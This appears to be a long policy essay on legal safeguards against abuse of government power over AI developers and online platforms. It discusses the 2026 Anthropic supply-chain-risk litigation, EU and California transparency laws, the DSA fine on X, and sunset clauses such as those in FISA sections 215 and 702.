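In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. A commander has good reason to worry about software whose maker may object to the mission, even if the maker is honest about its objections.

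The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither word implies a bad motive, so the law covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

On speech, the majority used much the same timeline as Lin and drew the opposite conclusion. In the majority's account, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a $200 million contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The majority said the Pentagon acted only when the company refused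 the contract term. It called Hegseth's insults "pungent" but said his post was about that refusal.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 act as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She argued that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing to enforce its own licence terms becomes a security risk if the Pentagon finds those terms unreasonable. At the hearing in May she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She did not decide the question of speech.

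Henderson's reading fits the surrounding words better, because "sabotage" and "maliciously" both describe hostile acts. The majority's reading has some support in the text, since the 2018 act refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary".

### Why the courts disagreed

The different wording helps explain why one designation fit its statute and the other did not, but it cannot explain the disagreement over speech, since both courts applied the same First Amendment. That disagreement came largely from which side had the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have excluded a company that refused the same terms but stayed silent. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, and found no causal link because a contract dispute explained it. Larch would face the same problem over its missing signature unless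 the licensing law shifted the burden of proof to the Model Safety Office.

The courts also focused on different facts. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether the model might refuse a task because of its training. Both findings can be true. Lin's case also included Trump's order and the contractor ban, which went far beyond military systems and are hard to explain as security measures.

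The last difference was deference, or how far judges accept an official's judgment in place of their own. According to CCIA, the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security. Lin accepted that deference was due but found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Nearly 150 former judges had urged the D.C. Circuit not to defer simply because the government invoked national security (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*).

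### What a company loses while it waits

The dates come mainly from Lin's order and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date (2026) | Days since the announcement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans |
| 9 March | 10 | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| 26 March | 27 | Lin suspends the measures before her |
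| 8 April | 40 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | 181 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | 210 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | 228 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. Before Lin's first order, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed to the company's growing revenue, but Lin gave this little weight because her order had protected the company in the meantime.

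In April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but refused to intervene. It gave more weight to the government's management of AI supplies during a war than to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". According to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts as a result but could still work with other agencies.

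The court agreed to expedite Anthropic's lawsuit but took 200 days to rule. The Pentagon had told its offices in early March to remove Claude within 180 days, so the deadline passed about three weeks before the court decided whether the removal was lawful. An official who expects to lose in court can still achieve their aim if the company's customers leave before the ruling.

Shorter bans may end before a judge rules on them. Lin acted very fast, but her first order still came 17 days after the lawsuit was filed. The Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and Fable ended after about two weeks.

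Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

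### Lessons for drafting an oversight power

The case suggests several rules for a law that lets officials block or exclude an AI company.

The broad word "manipulate" let the Pentagon treat an openly stated contract term as a threat. A law could require evidence of concealment or hostile intent before officials label a supplier a security risk. Ordinary disagreements would fall under the usual purchasing rules, and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

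Before penalizing a company, the government should show it the unclassified evidence and allow, say, two weeks for an answer. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied such a rule to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. Hesai's victory was limited, because the court sent the listing back for a proper procedure without cancelling it. Five weeks after that ruling, the court accepted notice after the fact for an American company, because the 2018 act lets officials delay notice in urgent cases.

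The official who negotiates with a company should not also assess how dangerous it is. Whoever makes that assessment should explain in writing which milder measures the agency considered and why they would fail. Section 3252 already requires this explanation, but Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters that left it out, and the omission had no effect until a judge looked for the explanation.

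The 2018 act sends the case straight to an appeals court, but that did not make it quick. A law could suspend the penalty automatically if no court has ruled within 60 days. This would sometimes help a dangerous supplier, so the penalty could stay in force for the most sensitive systems.

Officials who invoke a security exception because of urgency should have to convince a judge within days, and the judge should be able to read secret evidence in private. Officials' own conduct can cast doubt on their claim. The Pentagon, for example, called Claude an urgent threat while planning to keep using it for up to six months. A judge may still lack the knowledge to second-guess a military prediction, and a mistake could lead to deaths. That is a reason to let officials act before a judge reviews the decision in a narrow set of systems, but it does not justify a government-wide ban.

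### Who decides what the law means

Until 2024, a US court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation, a rule known as Chevron deference after a 1984 case. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished the rule 6–3. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still respect an agency's knowledge of the facts. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion.

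The old Chevron rule seems to have made a large difference. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, 2017) covers more than 1,500 agency interpretations that reached the appeals courts between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77% of the time when judges applied Chevron and about 39% when judges decided the question afresh. Some of that gap may exist because judges applied Chevron more often when the agency already had a good case.

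For an AI law, the change protects companies from an official who stretches "catastrophic risk" to include satire. It also gives companies more chances to defeat a sensible rule, which helps the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss described. It does not help much when the dispute is about a prediction. In the Anthropic case, the majority interpreted "manipulate" for itself and still sided with the Pentagon, then deferred to it on how serious the danger was.

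### Judges' politics

Moving decisions from officials to judges still leaves them with people chosen by politicians. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein examined appeals court votes on decisions of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board. When a decision was liberal, judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted to uphold it about seven times in ten, and Republican appointees about six times in ten. When it was conservative, Republican appointees upheld it about seven times in ten, and Democratic appointees only a little more than half the time. Judges' votes therefore differed by party, but both groups often voted against their presumed preferences.

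Richard Revesz's 1997 study of environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit found that the party of a judge's two colleagues on a panel predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own party did. Panels with appointees of both parties are therefore a useful safeguard, but random assignment does not guarantee them. When Anthropic sued, Democratic presidents had appointed seven of the D.C. Circuit's eleven active judges. A random panel of three drawn from those eleven, leaving out the semi-retired judges who also sit, would have a Republican-appointed majority about 28% of the time.

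The Anthropic rulings fit the pattern only partly. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But Henderson, who wrote the strongest criticism of the Pentagon in the D.C. case, is a George H. W. Bush appointee.

### Slower rules

Agencies that expect lawsuits may spend years preparing each rule, a problem that legal scholars call ossification. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 major rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. ChatGPT has existed for only about four years, so a rule on testing AI models could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

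Courts may not be the main cause of slow rulemaking. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied several decades of Interior Department rules and found that the department could still issue many of them fairly quickly. But routine rules may move fast while the controversial ones, which companies challenge, stall.

Lawsuits can also push an agency toward other tools. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how the US car safety agency turned from writing standards to ordering recalls after judges rejected some of its early rules. An AI regulator under the same pressure might prefer private letters and voluntary pledges, which are much harder to challenge in court.

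### Companies that never sue

Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits at once, and dozens of outside groups filed briefs in its support. A developer like Larch might run out of money before the first hearing, and it may also want a licence next year from the officials it would be suing. Most misuse of this kind would leave no court record, so counting lawsuits understates how common it is.

Even rich companies often settle. In 2025 President Trump issued orders punishing several large law firms because of the clients they represented or the lawyers they employed. Four firms sued and all four won in the trial courts, but nine others made deals with the White House, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. One of the firms that sued, WilmerHale, later represented Anthropic.

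Small companies sometimes reach the Supreme Court with help from groups that want to set a precedent. In *Loper Bright*, herring fishing businesses objected to paying for government monitors on their boats, and legal groups opposed to Chevron deference took up their cases. A law could make small developers less dependent on such allies by paying their legal costs when they win, letting trade associations sue for their members, and offering a cheap appeal to an independent tribunal before court.

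### Appeals under the EU AI Act

A developer of a general-purpose model has about two months to challenge a European Commission decision under the AI Act in the EU's General Court. The court's ruling can be appealed to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. National authorities handle most other AI systems, and companies can challenge those authorities' decisions in national courts.

The Act includes some of the protections that Anthropic lacked. Before it fines a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. It must also give reasons for its decisions. The EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, a stronger power than most American courts have over an agency's penalties. A developer that the Commission classes as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months.

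EU law also recognizes "misuse of powers" as a separate ground, which applies when an official uses a power mainly for something other than its legal purpose. This closely matches politicized enforcement and mission creep, but companies rarely prove it because judges demand objective and consistent evidence of the hidden purpose. When the Commission makes a complex technical assessment, judges usually intervene only if there is an obvious error.

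Challenging a decision in a European court does not suspend it. A judge can order a suspension, but rarely does so for a purely financial loss because the court assumes money can be repaid later. Final rulings can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine only in 2022. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European developer in Anthropic's position would have to rely on procurement law and its own country's courts.

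## Transparency rules for companies and for regulators

Lawmakers often promise "transparency", which covers two separate duties. Company disclosure obliges a developer or platform to tell the public or the state what it does, such as how many posts it removed. Regulator disclosure obliges officials to publish what they ask of companies, what they find and what they decide. A developer can challenge a regulator's decision in court only if it knows the reasons, and outsiders can notice unequal treatment only if they can see how the regulator handled other companies.

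Recent laws have mostly added disclosure requirements for companies. These help outsiders check companies, but they do little to restrain officials and sometimes give them a way to pressure companies over opinions. Disclosure by regulators has a better record of limiting abuse, mainly where a court, legislature or inspector could act on the information.

### Europe's database of moderation decisions

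Under the DSA, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain, including the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to appeal. Platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

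*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the 630 million records that the eight largest social networks filed for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day, with the totals in the platforms' own published reports. The two sources should describe the same activity.

| Platform | Type of action | In the database | In the platform's report |
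|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Its own enforcement of its rules | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | Its own enforcement of its rules | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | Its own enforcement of its rules | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | Response to a notice of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | Response to a notice of illegal content | None | 388,095 |

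The comparison cannot show which figure is right or why they differ, and it would miss any action a platform left out of both. All eight platforms had faults in their data. X sent no records on 52 days, and its median delay was about a month. It labeled almost all its records as synthetic media that staff removed manually on the day it appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

Even perfect data would reveal little about viewpoint control, because the records do not include the posts. Removals for "hate speech" look the same whether the posts threatened a minority or mocked a minister. Platforms also do not have to file a record when they obey a formal removal order from a national authority, so the database omits these removals, and platforms report only totals for them.

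In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections and found no meaningful change in enforcement. They could not tell whether the platforms had not adjusted their enforcement or the database's format had hidden the changes.

### What Germany's reports could not settle

Germany's NetzDG, the content-removal law that other governments copied, also required large platforms to publish a report every six months. Critics had predicted that platforms would delete too much, and the reports were an obvious place to look for evidence of this.

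The complaint counts that platforms published under Germany's Network Enforcement Act depended heavily on how each company took complaints. For the second half of 2018, Facebook reported 500 complaints and YouTube 250,957. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, reports that observers attributed Facebook's low count to its complicated complaints procedure. In 2019 the German authority fined Facebook €2 million, accusing it of listing only a fraction of the complaints it had received. The fine shows that a regulator can enforce a duty to count complaints properly.

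But better counts would not have answered the critics' question, because the reports gave the number of posts that companies removed and not the posts themselves, so nobody could check how many were lawful. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found that in the first half of 2022 Twitter removed 118,938 of the 829,370 items people reported, or 14%. The large platforms made most removals under their own rules instead of German law. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, concluded that the first reports were unsuitable as a basis for developing the law. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* treats the large number of complaints as a sign of success. That number shows that people used the complaint forms, but not whether the companies decided correctly.

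### When a duty to explain becomes pressure

California went further in 2022 with AB 587. The law required large social media companies to tell the state's Attorney General twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Legislators later added drug distribution to the list. The companies also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and what they did about them. The Attorney General could sue over a material omission or misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

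A California law required social media companies to report on their content moderation policies, but it did not require anyone to remove a post. A trial judge therefore saw it as a request for plain facts about existing policies and refused to block it when X sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports would make a company state its opinion on contested political questions, such as whether posts about election fraud are misinformation. Courts test such compelled speech under "strict scrutiny", which a law survives only if it is narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. The judges thought the state could have asked for less, such as a sample of removed posts without the company's reasons.

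They also accepted that any answer would draw public criticism of a company, though they declined to consider whether officials had wanted that. The lawsuits are a more direct form of pressure. To prove that a company misrepresented its policy on misinformation, the Attorney General would have to argue about which posts are misinformation. A company could avoid that argument by moderating the way it thinks the Attorney General would like.

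In February 2025 California settled and conceded that part of the law violated the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News Service's *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The category reports are permanently blocked, but companies must still post their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. Law professor Eric Goldman called what remains "basically a smoldering wreck" in his blog post *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* (2025).

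The ruling is relevant to public logs of what AI classifiers block. A law that requires developers to publish their own categories and error rates mostly compels them to disclose facts. A law that names "extremism" and requires each developer to define it repeats California's mistake. The European Commission has more leverage than California had, because it can fine a platform whose account of risks to "civic discourse" it finds inadequate.

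### AI disclosure laws in court

AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the information is a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on 4 March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

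xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, expected a decision later in the year (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief defending the law on the ground that it helps people make informed decisions as citizens. Lawfare, a legal publication, expects the outcome to turn on how strictly the court decides to examine the law. If the judges treat a data summary like ordinary product information, the law should survive easily. Under the strict test from *X Corp. v. Bonta* it might not.

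AB 2013 is less open to viewpoint control than AB 587 because a dataset's source is a matter of fact, but an official could still ask why a developer used one newspaper's archive and left out another's.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The grounds were all about transparency or deceptive design:

- X sold its blue checkmark, which had once meant that Twitter had confirmed who owned an account. Staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application.
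- Its public archive of advertisements was slow and incomplete. The search tool made users wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds even for an empty report, and only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of French users were in the archive.
- It kept researchers from its public data. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of them by that May.

These details come from Fabbri (2026), *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The day before the fine, Vice President JD Vance wrote that the EU was about to punish X "for not engaging in censorship". Secretary of State Marco Rubio later described the decision as "censoring Americans", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, replied that the decision had "nothing to do with censorship".

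Virkkunen was right as far as the three stated grounds go, because none of them depends on what anyone posted and X could have complied without removing any posts. Jackson and Szóka (2026) add in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* that the checkmark would probably count as deceptive under American law too.

A neutral rule can still hide politicized enforcement if officials apply it only to a critic. On the day it fined X, the European Commission closed a similar case over TikTok's advertising archive without a fine, after TikTok promised changes. The difference may simply reflect who cooperated, but outsiders need to see both case files to check this. The Commission accepted X's corrective measures on 15 July 2026 (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul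 the fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

### The Commission's own secrecy

People argued about the European Commission's €120 million fine on X for almost eight weeks without seeing the decision, until Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee obtained the 183-page text by subpoena and published it. The Commission told Jahangir and Hendrix (2026, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*) that it publishes every decision after removing confidential information, but its own version came months later.

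The leak helped the Commission's case. The Republicans claimed that the Commission had fined X for refusing to hand over data about Americans. Jackson and Szóka could check this claim against the leaked text, which faults X for turning away American researchers studying risks in the EU. They could not fully settle the point because the page the committee cited was partly redacted.

The Commission also withheld X's first annual risk assessment, a report that the DSA requires platforms to publish eventually. When a journalist requested it in September 2023, the Commission refused without examining which passages were sensitive, presuming that releasing any of it would harm X's commercial interests and the investigation. X later published a redacted version. In May 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found maladministration.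 The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU bodies but cannot force them to comply, and the Commission had already rejected the Ombudsman's recommendation to assess the report individually.

The Commission argued, among other things, that X might not answer a consultation, leaving officials to judge for themselves what was commercially sensitive. The Ombudsman answered that by this logic the EU could never release a document that an outsider wrote. The Commission also called the public's interest in checking X's compliance a private one. That position is especially weak because the Commission had just fined X for withholding information from researchers.

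The presumption also covers the Commission's requests to companies. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a Republican report, alleges that Commission efforts to control speech "largely occurred in secret" before the committee's subpoenas. Committee Democrats had called an earlier Republican report on the subject misleading. A public register of requests would let readers judge such claims without relying on documents that one party selected.

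### Does publication change what officials do?

The clearest example comes from American tax enforcement. In May 2013 the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported that staff had singled out applications for tax-exempt status by looking for names such as "Tea Party", a conservative movement. The IRS had rejected none of the 296 applications reviewed, but 160 were still waiting, some after more than three years. An office with no deadline could leave Larch waiting in the same way. The acting head of the IRS resigned the day after the report, and a new head suspended the lists of search terms within weeks.

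That report concentrated on conservative groups, but a second report in 2017 showed that staff had also searched for left-wing terms such as "Occupy". Inspectors need to sample every kind of target, including those no legislator has asked about.

Publishing enforcement statistics broken down by target has a more mixed record. New York's police recorded the race of people they stopped on the street and reported the figures to the city council, but stops still rose from about 97,000 in 2002 to almost 686,000 in 2011. In August 2013 a federal judge, relying on records of 4.4 million stops, ruled that the way police conducted the stops was unconstitutional. Police made about 46,000 stops in 2014. The decline began before the ruling, while the lawsuit and public criticism were building, so the statistics cannot explain all of it.

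The case that publishing governments' removal requests deters them is weaker. Google has published the number it receives since 2010, and that number has grown many times over, though Google's services have grown too. Publicity can help when an official's colleagues are ready to object. The European Commission disowned Thierry Breton's letter to Elon Musk the day after he posted it, but might never have learned of it if he had made a phone call instead.

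### What officials may fairly keep back

Officials have good reasons to withhold some information. A test report that includes the successful prompts would teach people how to get weapons instructions from a model. Announcing an investigation too early lets a company destroy evidence, and may ruin a company that did nothing wrong. Publishing the names of staff can also endanger them. After the fine, Musk threatened a response "against the individuals who took this action against me".

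Each reason justifies withholding particular details for a limited time. Officials can publish the number of successful attacks without the prompts, delay news of an investigation until it ends, and name the office and its head but not junior staff. The halt to CAISI's publications went much further. Trade secrets need the same treatment, with the regulator deciding passage by passage what to withhold and the company free to appeal. Fabbri argues that researchers could, in principle, have reproduced most of the findings against X without confidential information. If so, business secrets explain little of the Commission's silence.

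### A minimum list, tested on one decision

The DSA's statement of reasons is a useful model, and lawmakers could require regulators to publish a similar statement for each of their own decisions. Suppose the Model Safety Office suspends Larch's chatbot for 30 days with a letter that says only that the model is unsafe. A law with a minimum disclosure list would have required the office to publish the items on that list within two weeks.

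| Item | Larch's case | Misuse it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The measure and its length | Suspension for 30 days | Bans with no end date |
| The legal ground and how the facts meet it | The model gave usable steps toward a biological weapon | Mission creep, viewpoint control |
| The test results | 6 of 200 attempts succeeded | An invented danger |
| What started the case | A call from the minister's staff, nine days after the referendum answer | Political capture |
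| Every case under the same rule in the past two years | Meridian's model failed 9 of 200 attempts and stayed on sale while the company fixed it | Politicized enforcement, industry capture |
| Milder measures the Office considered | None | A punishment out of proportion |
| What it withheld, why, and until when | The 200 prompts, for security, with a review after a year | Needless secrecy |

Larch's model was dangerous, so the Office had a lawful reason to act. But the published record shows that Larch, a critic, was treated more harshly than Meridian despite a better result. The record doesn't show whether the Office wanted to punish Larch or please Meridian, but a journalist or a judge would know what to ask next. The right remedy may be to suspend Meridian's model as well.

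A dishonest director could get around the list by never testing Meridian, which would leave the Office with no comparable case to publish. A half-yearly table of tests, information requests and penalties for each company would show that the Office had tested Larch four times and Meridian never. The director could also record the minister's call as a routine check, and only an inspector with access to the Office's messages would discover this.

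Statistics work best when there are many cases. Suppose the Office handles 40 late filings in a year, 10 of them from companies that have criticized the government, and issues fines for 12. If 6 of those fines went to critics, chance alone would produce at least that many fines for critics only about 3% of the time. But if only four companies hold licences and one is a critic, a single fine would land on the critic by chance a quarter of the time. With so few frontier developers, outsiders would learn more from comparing the files one by one.

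## Sunset clauses and forced renewal

Publishing a regulator's decisions changes little unless someone acts on them. Legislators can commit themselves to reviewing those decisions by writing a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless they vote to renew it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the dead should not govern the living, so every law should expire after 19 years, his estimate of the length of a generation.

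### Why the default matters

Without a sunset clause, a power continues until its opponents win a vote to end it. In the United States they also need the signature of the president, who may be the one misusing the power. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248–181 vote to override him fell short of the required two-thirds. If a power expires by default, the president cannot preserve it with a veto and has to persuade Congress to renew it. A sunset clause is one of the few checks on a president that *Trump v. Slaughter* left untouched.

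If a power has a 90% chance of renewal at each vote, its chance of surviving five votes is 0.9⁵, or 59%. On average it would fail at the tenth vote, which is after 20 years if legislators vote every two years. This assumes the votes are independent, but a legislature that has renewed a power four times may do it again out of habit.

A sunset clause is useful only if legislators end abused powers more often than well-run ones, so the review before the vote matters more than the expiry date. If legislators review the evidence and renew a well-run power 95% of the time and an abused one 70% of the time, the well-run power has a 77% chance of surviving five votes and the abused one has a 17% chance. If they skip the review and renew every power 90% of the time, five votes will end about 41% of both well-run and abused powers.

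### Section 215: eight extensions and a pandemic

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing", such as business records, for terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress set the section to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions. One lasted about five weeks, and another was part of a defense spending act, so members who opposed that extension would have had to vote against military funding too.

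From 2006 the NSA used section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress extended the section four times between December 2009 and May 2011, while the program was secret. Renewal reviews cannot detect abuse when most of the people who would object do not know about it. The procedure worked much better after Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress renewed it with new limits that ended the bulk collection.

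The section expired for good on 15 March 2020. The next day the Senate passed a 77-day extension, according to FPRI's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020), but the House never took it up. The law firm Wiley's *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) describes the expiry as lost in the rush of coronavirus legislation. In May the Senate passed a longer renewal with changes, but *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (Klitenic and Serafino, 2020) already described its passage as unclear. President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill.

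Section 215 expired because of a pandemic and a president's quarrel with the FBI, not because Congress had decided it was a bad power. The law reverted to its October 2001 text, which covered the records of only four kinds of business. Agents could still use the wider power in investigations that had begun before the expiry date.

### Section 702: a deadline that did not stop the collection

Section 702, added in 2008, lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. This includes their messages with Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal has set a new end date and that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law.

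The 2024 renewal of FISA Section 702 shows that a forced vote can both limit and widen a power. Congress required the FBI's deputy director to approve most searches for politicians, candidates and journalists, which guards against politicized enforcement. It also let intelligence agencies collect information about drug trafficking and required more kinds of companies to help them. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the privacy site anoni.net. The 2024 law does not explain the whole drop, because it mostly wrote into statute approval procedures that the FBI already had.

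That renewal lasted two years, and Congress failed to agree on another.

| Date (2026) | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years, then 18 months | Both fail, and Congress extends the power to 30 April |
| 29 April | Three years, plus a ban on a central bank digital currency | The House passes it 235–191, but the Senate won't accept it |
| 30 April | 45 days | Both houses pass it, 261–111 in the House |
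| 5 June | A further extension | A procedural vote fails in the Senate |
| 11 June | To 2 July | The House rejects it 198–218 |
| 12 June | | Section 702 expires |

House leaders had added the currency ban to win votes (Cappelletti, 2026, *Senate approves short-term extension of FISA hours before expiration*). The 45-day extension passed after Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, won a promise that the government would be asked to release a secret court opinion on the program within 15 days (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*). The opinion was still unpublished in early December.

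Democrats who normally support the program voted against the last extension because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, on the prospect of Pulte searching for Americans' messages: "It's a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old." Himes was applying the opponent's-hands test, and the deadline let the minority party act on that concern by withholding its votes.

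The agencies kept collecting anyway. A special court approves the program for a year at a time, and its March 2026 approval remains valid until March 2027. Himes warned that nobody had tested in court whether companies must still cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a close precedent from 2008, when the court ruled that orders issued under an expired predecessor law remained binding. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, accused the program's supporters of falsely warning that surveillance would "go dark" to get a renewal without reforms.

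The grace period means a lapse does little immediate harm, but it also lets Congress put off the decision. In November, senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the power before the new Congress arrived, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). One Republican senator hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, as Congress had done with a short extension in 2023.

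### The cyber-sharing law: one senator's leverage

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks with the government and one another. Its ten-year term and the government's funding both ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived the law in the bill that ended the resulting 43-day shutdown. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second, later lapse. In September 2026 another temporary funding bill moved the law's expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

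Few people oppose the law, but a long renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Paul has long objected to the cybersecurity agency CISA's contacts with social media platforms, which were also at issue in *Murthy*. That complaint, whether or not it is justified, has little to do with whether a bank may report a hacker's address. Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the "must-pass" defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). That would get around Paul, but it would also avoid a separate debate on the law.

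### Europe's temporary permission to scan messages

In December 2020, EU rules protecting the confidentiality of private messages began to cover online messaging services, which made it legally doubtful whether companies could still scan messages for child abuse images. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, and reports of such images from the EU fell by more than half over the following months. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let companies scan voluntarily until August 2024, by which time it expected to have a permanent law. The permanent law stalled, and in 2024 the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

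The exemption then expired. The European Parliament had rejected a plan to continue scanning private messages without court involvement, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. In July Parliament agreed to an urgent procedure to revive the exemption (Lekander (2026), *EU now one step away from reviving private message scanning rules*). It dropped the demand for court approval but insisted on excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. National governments accepted this on 23 July, and the exemption now runs until April 2028.

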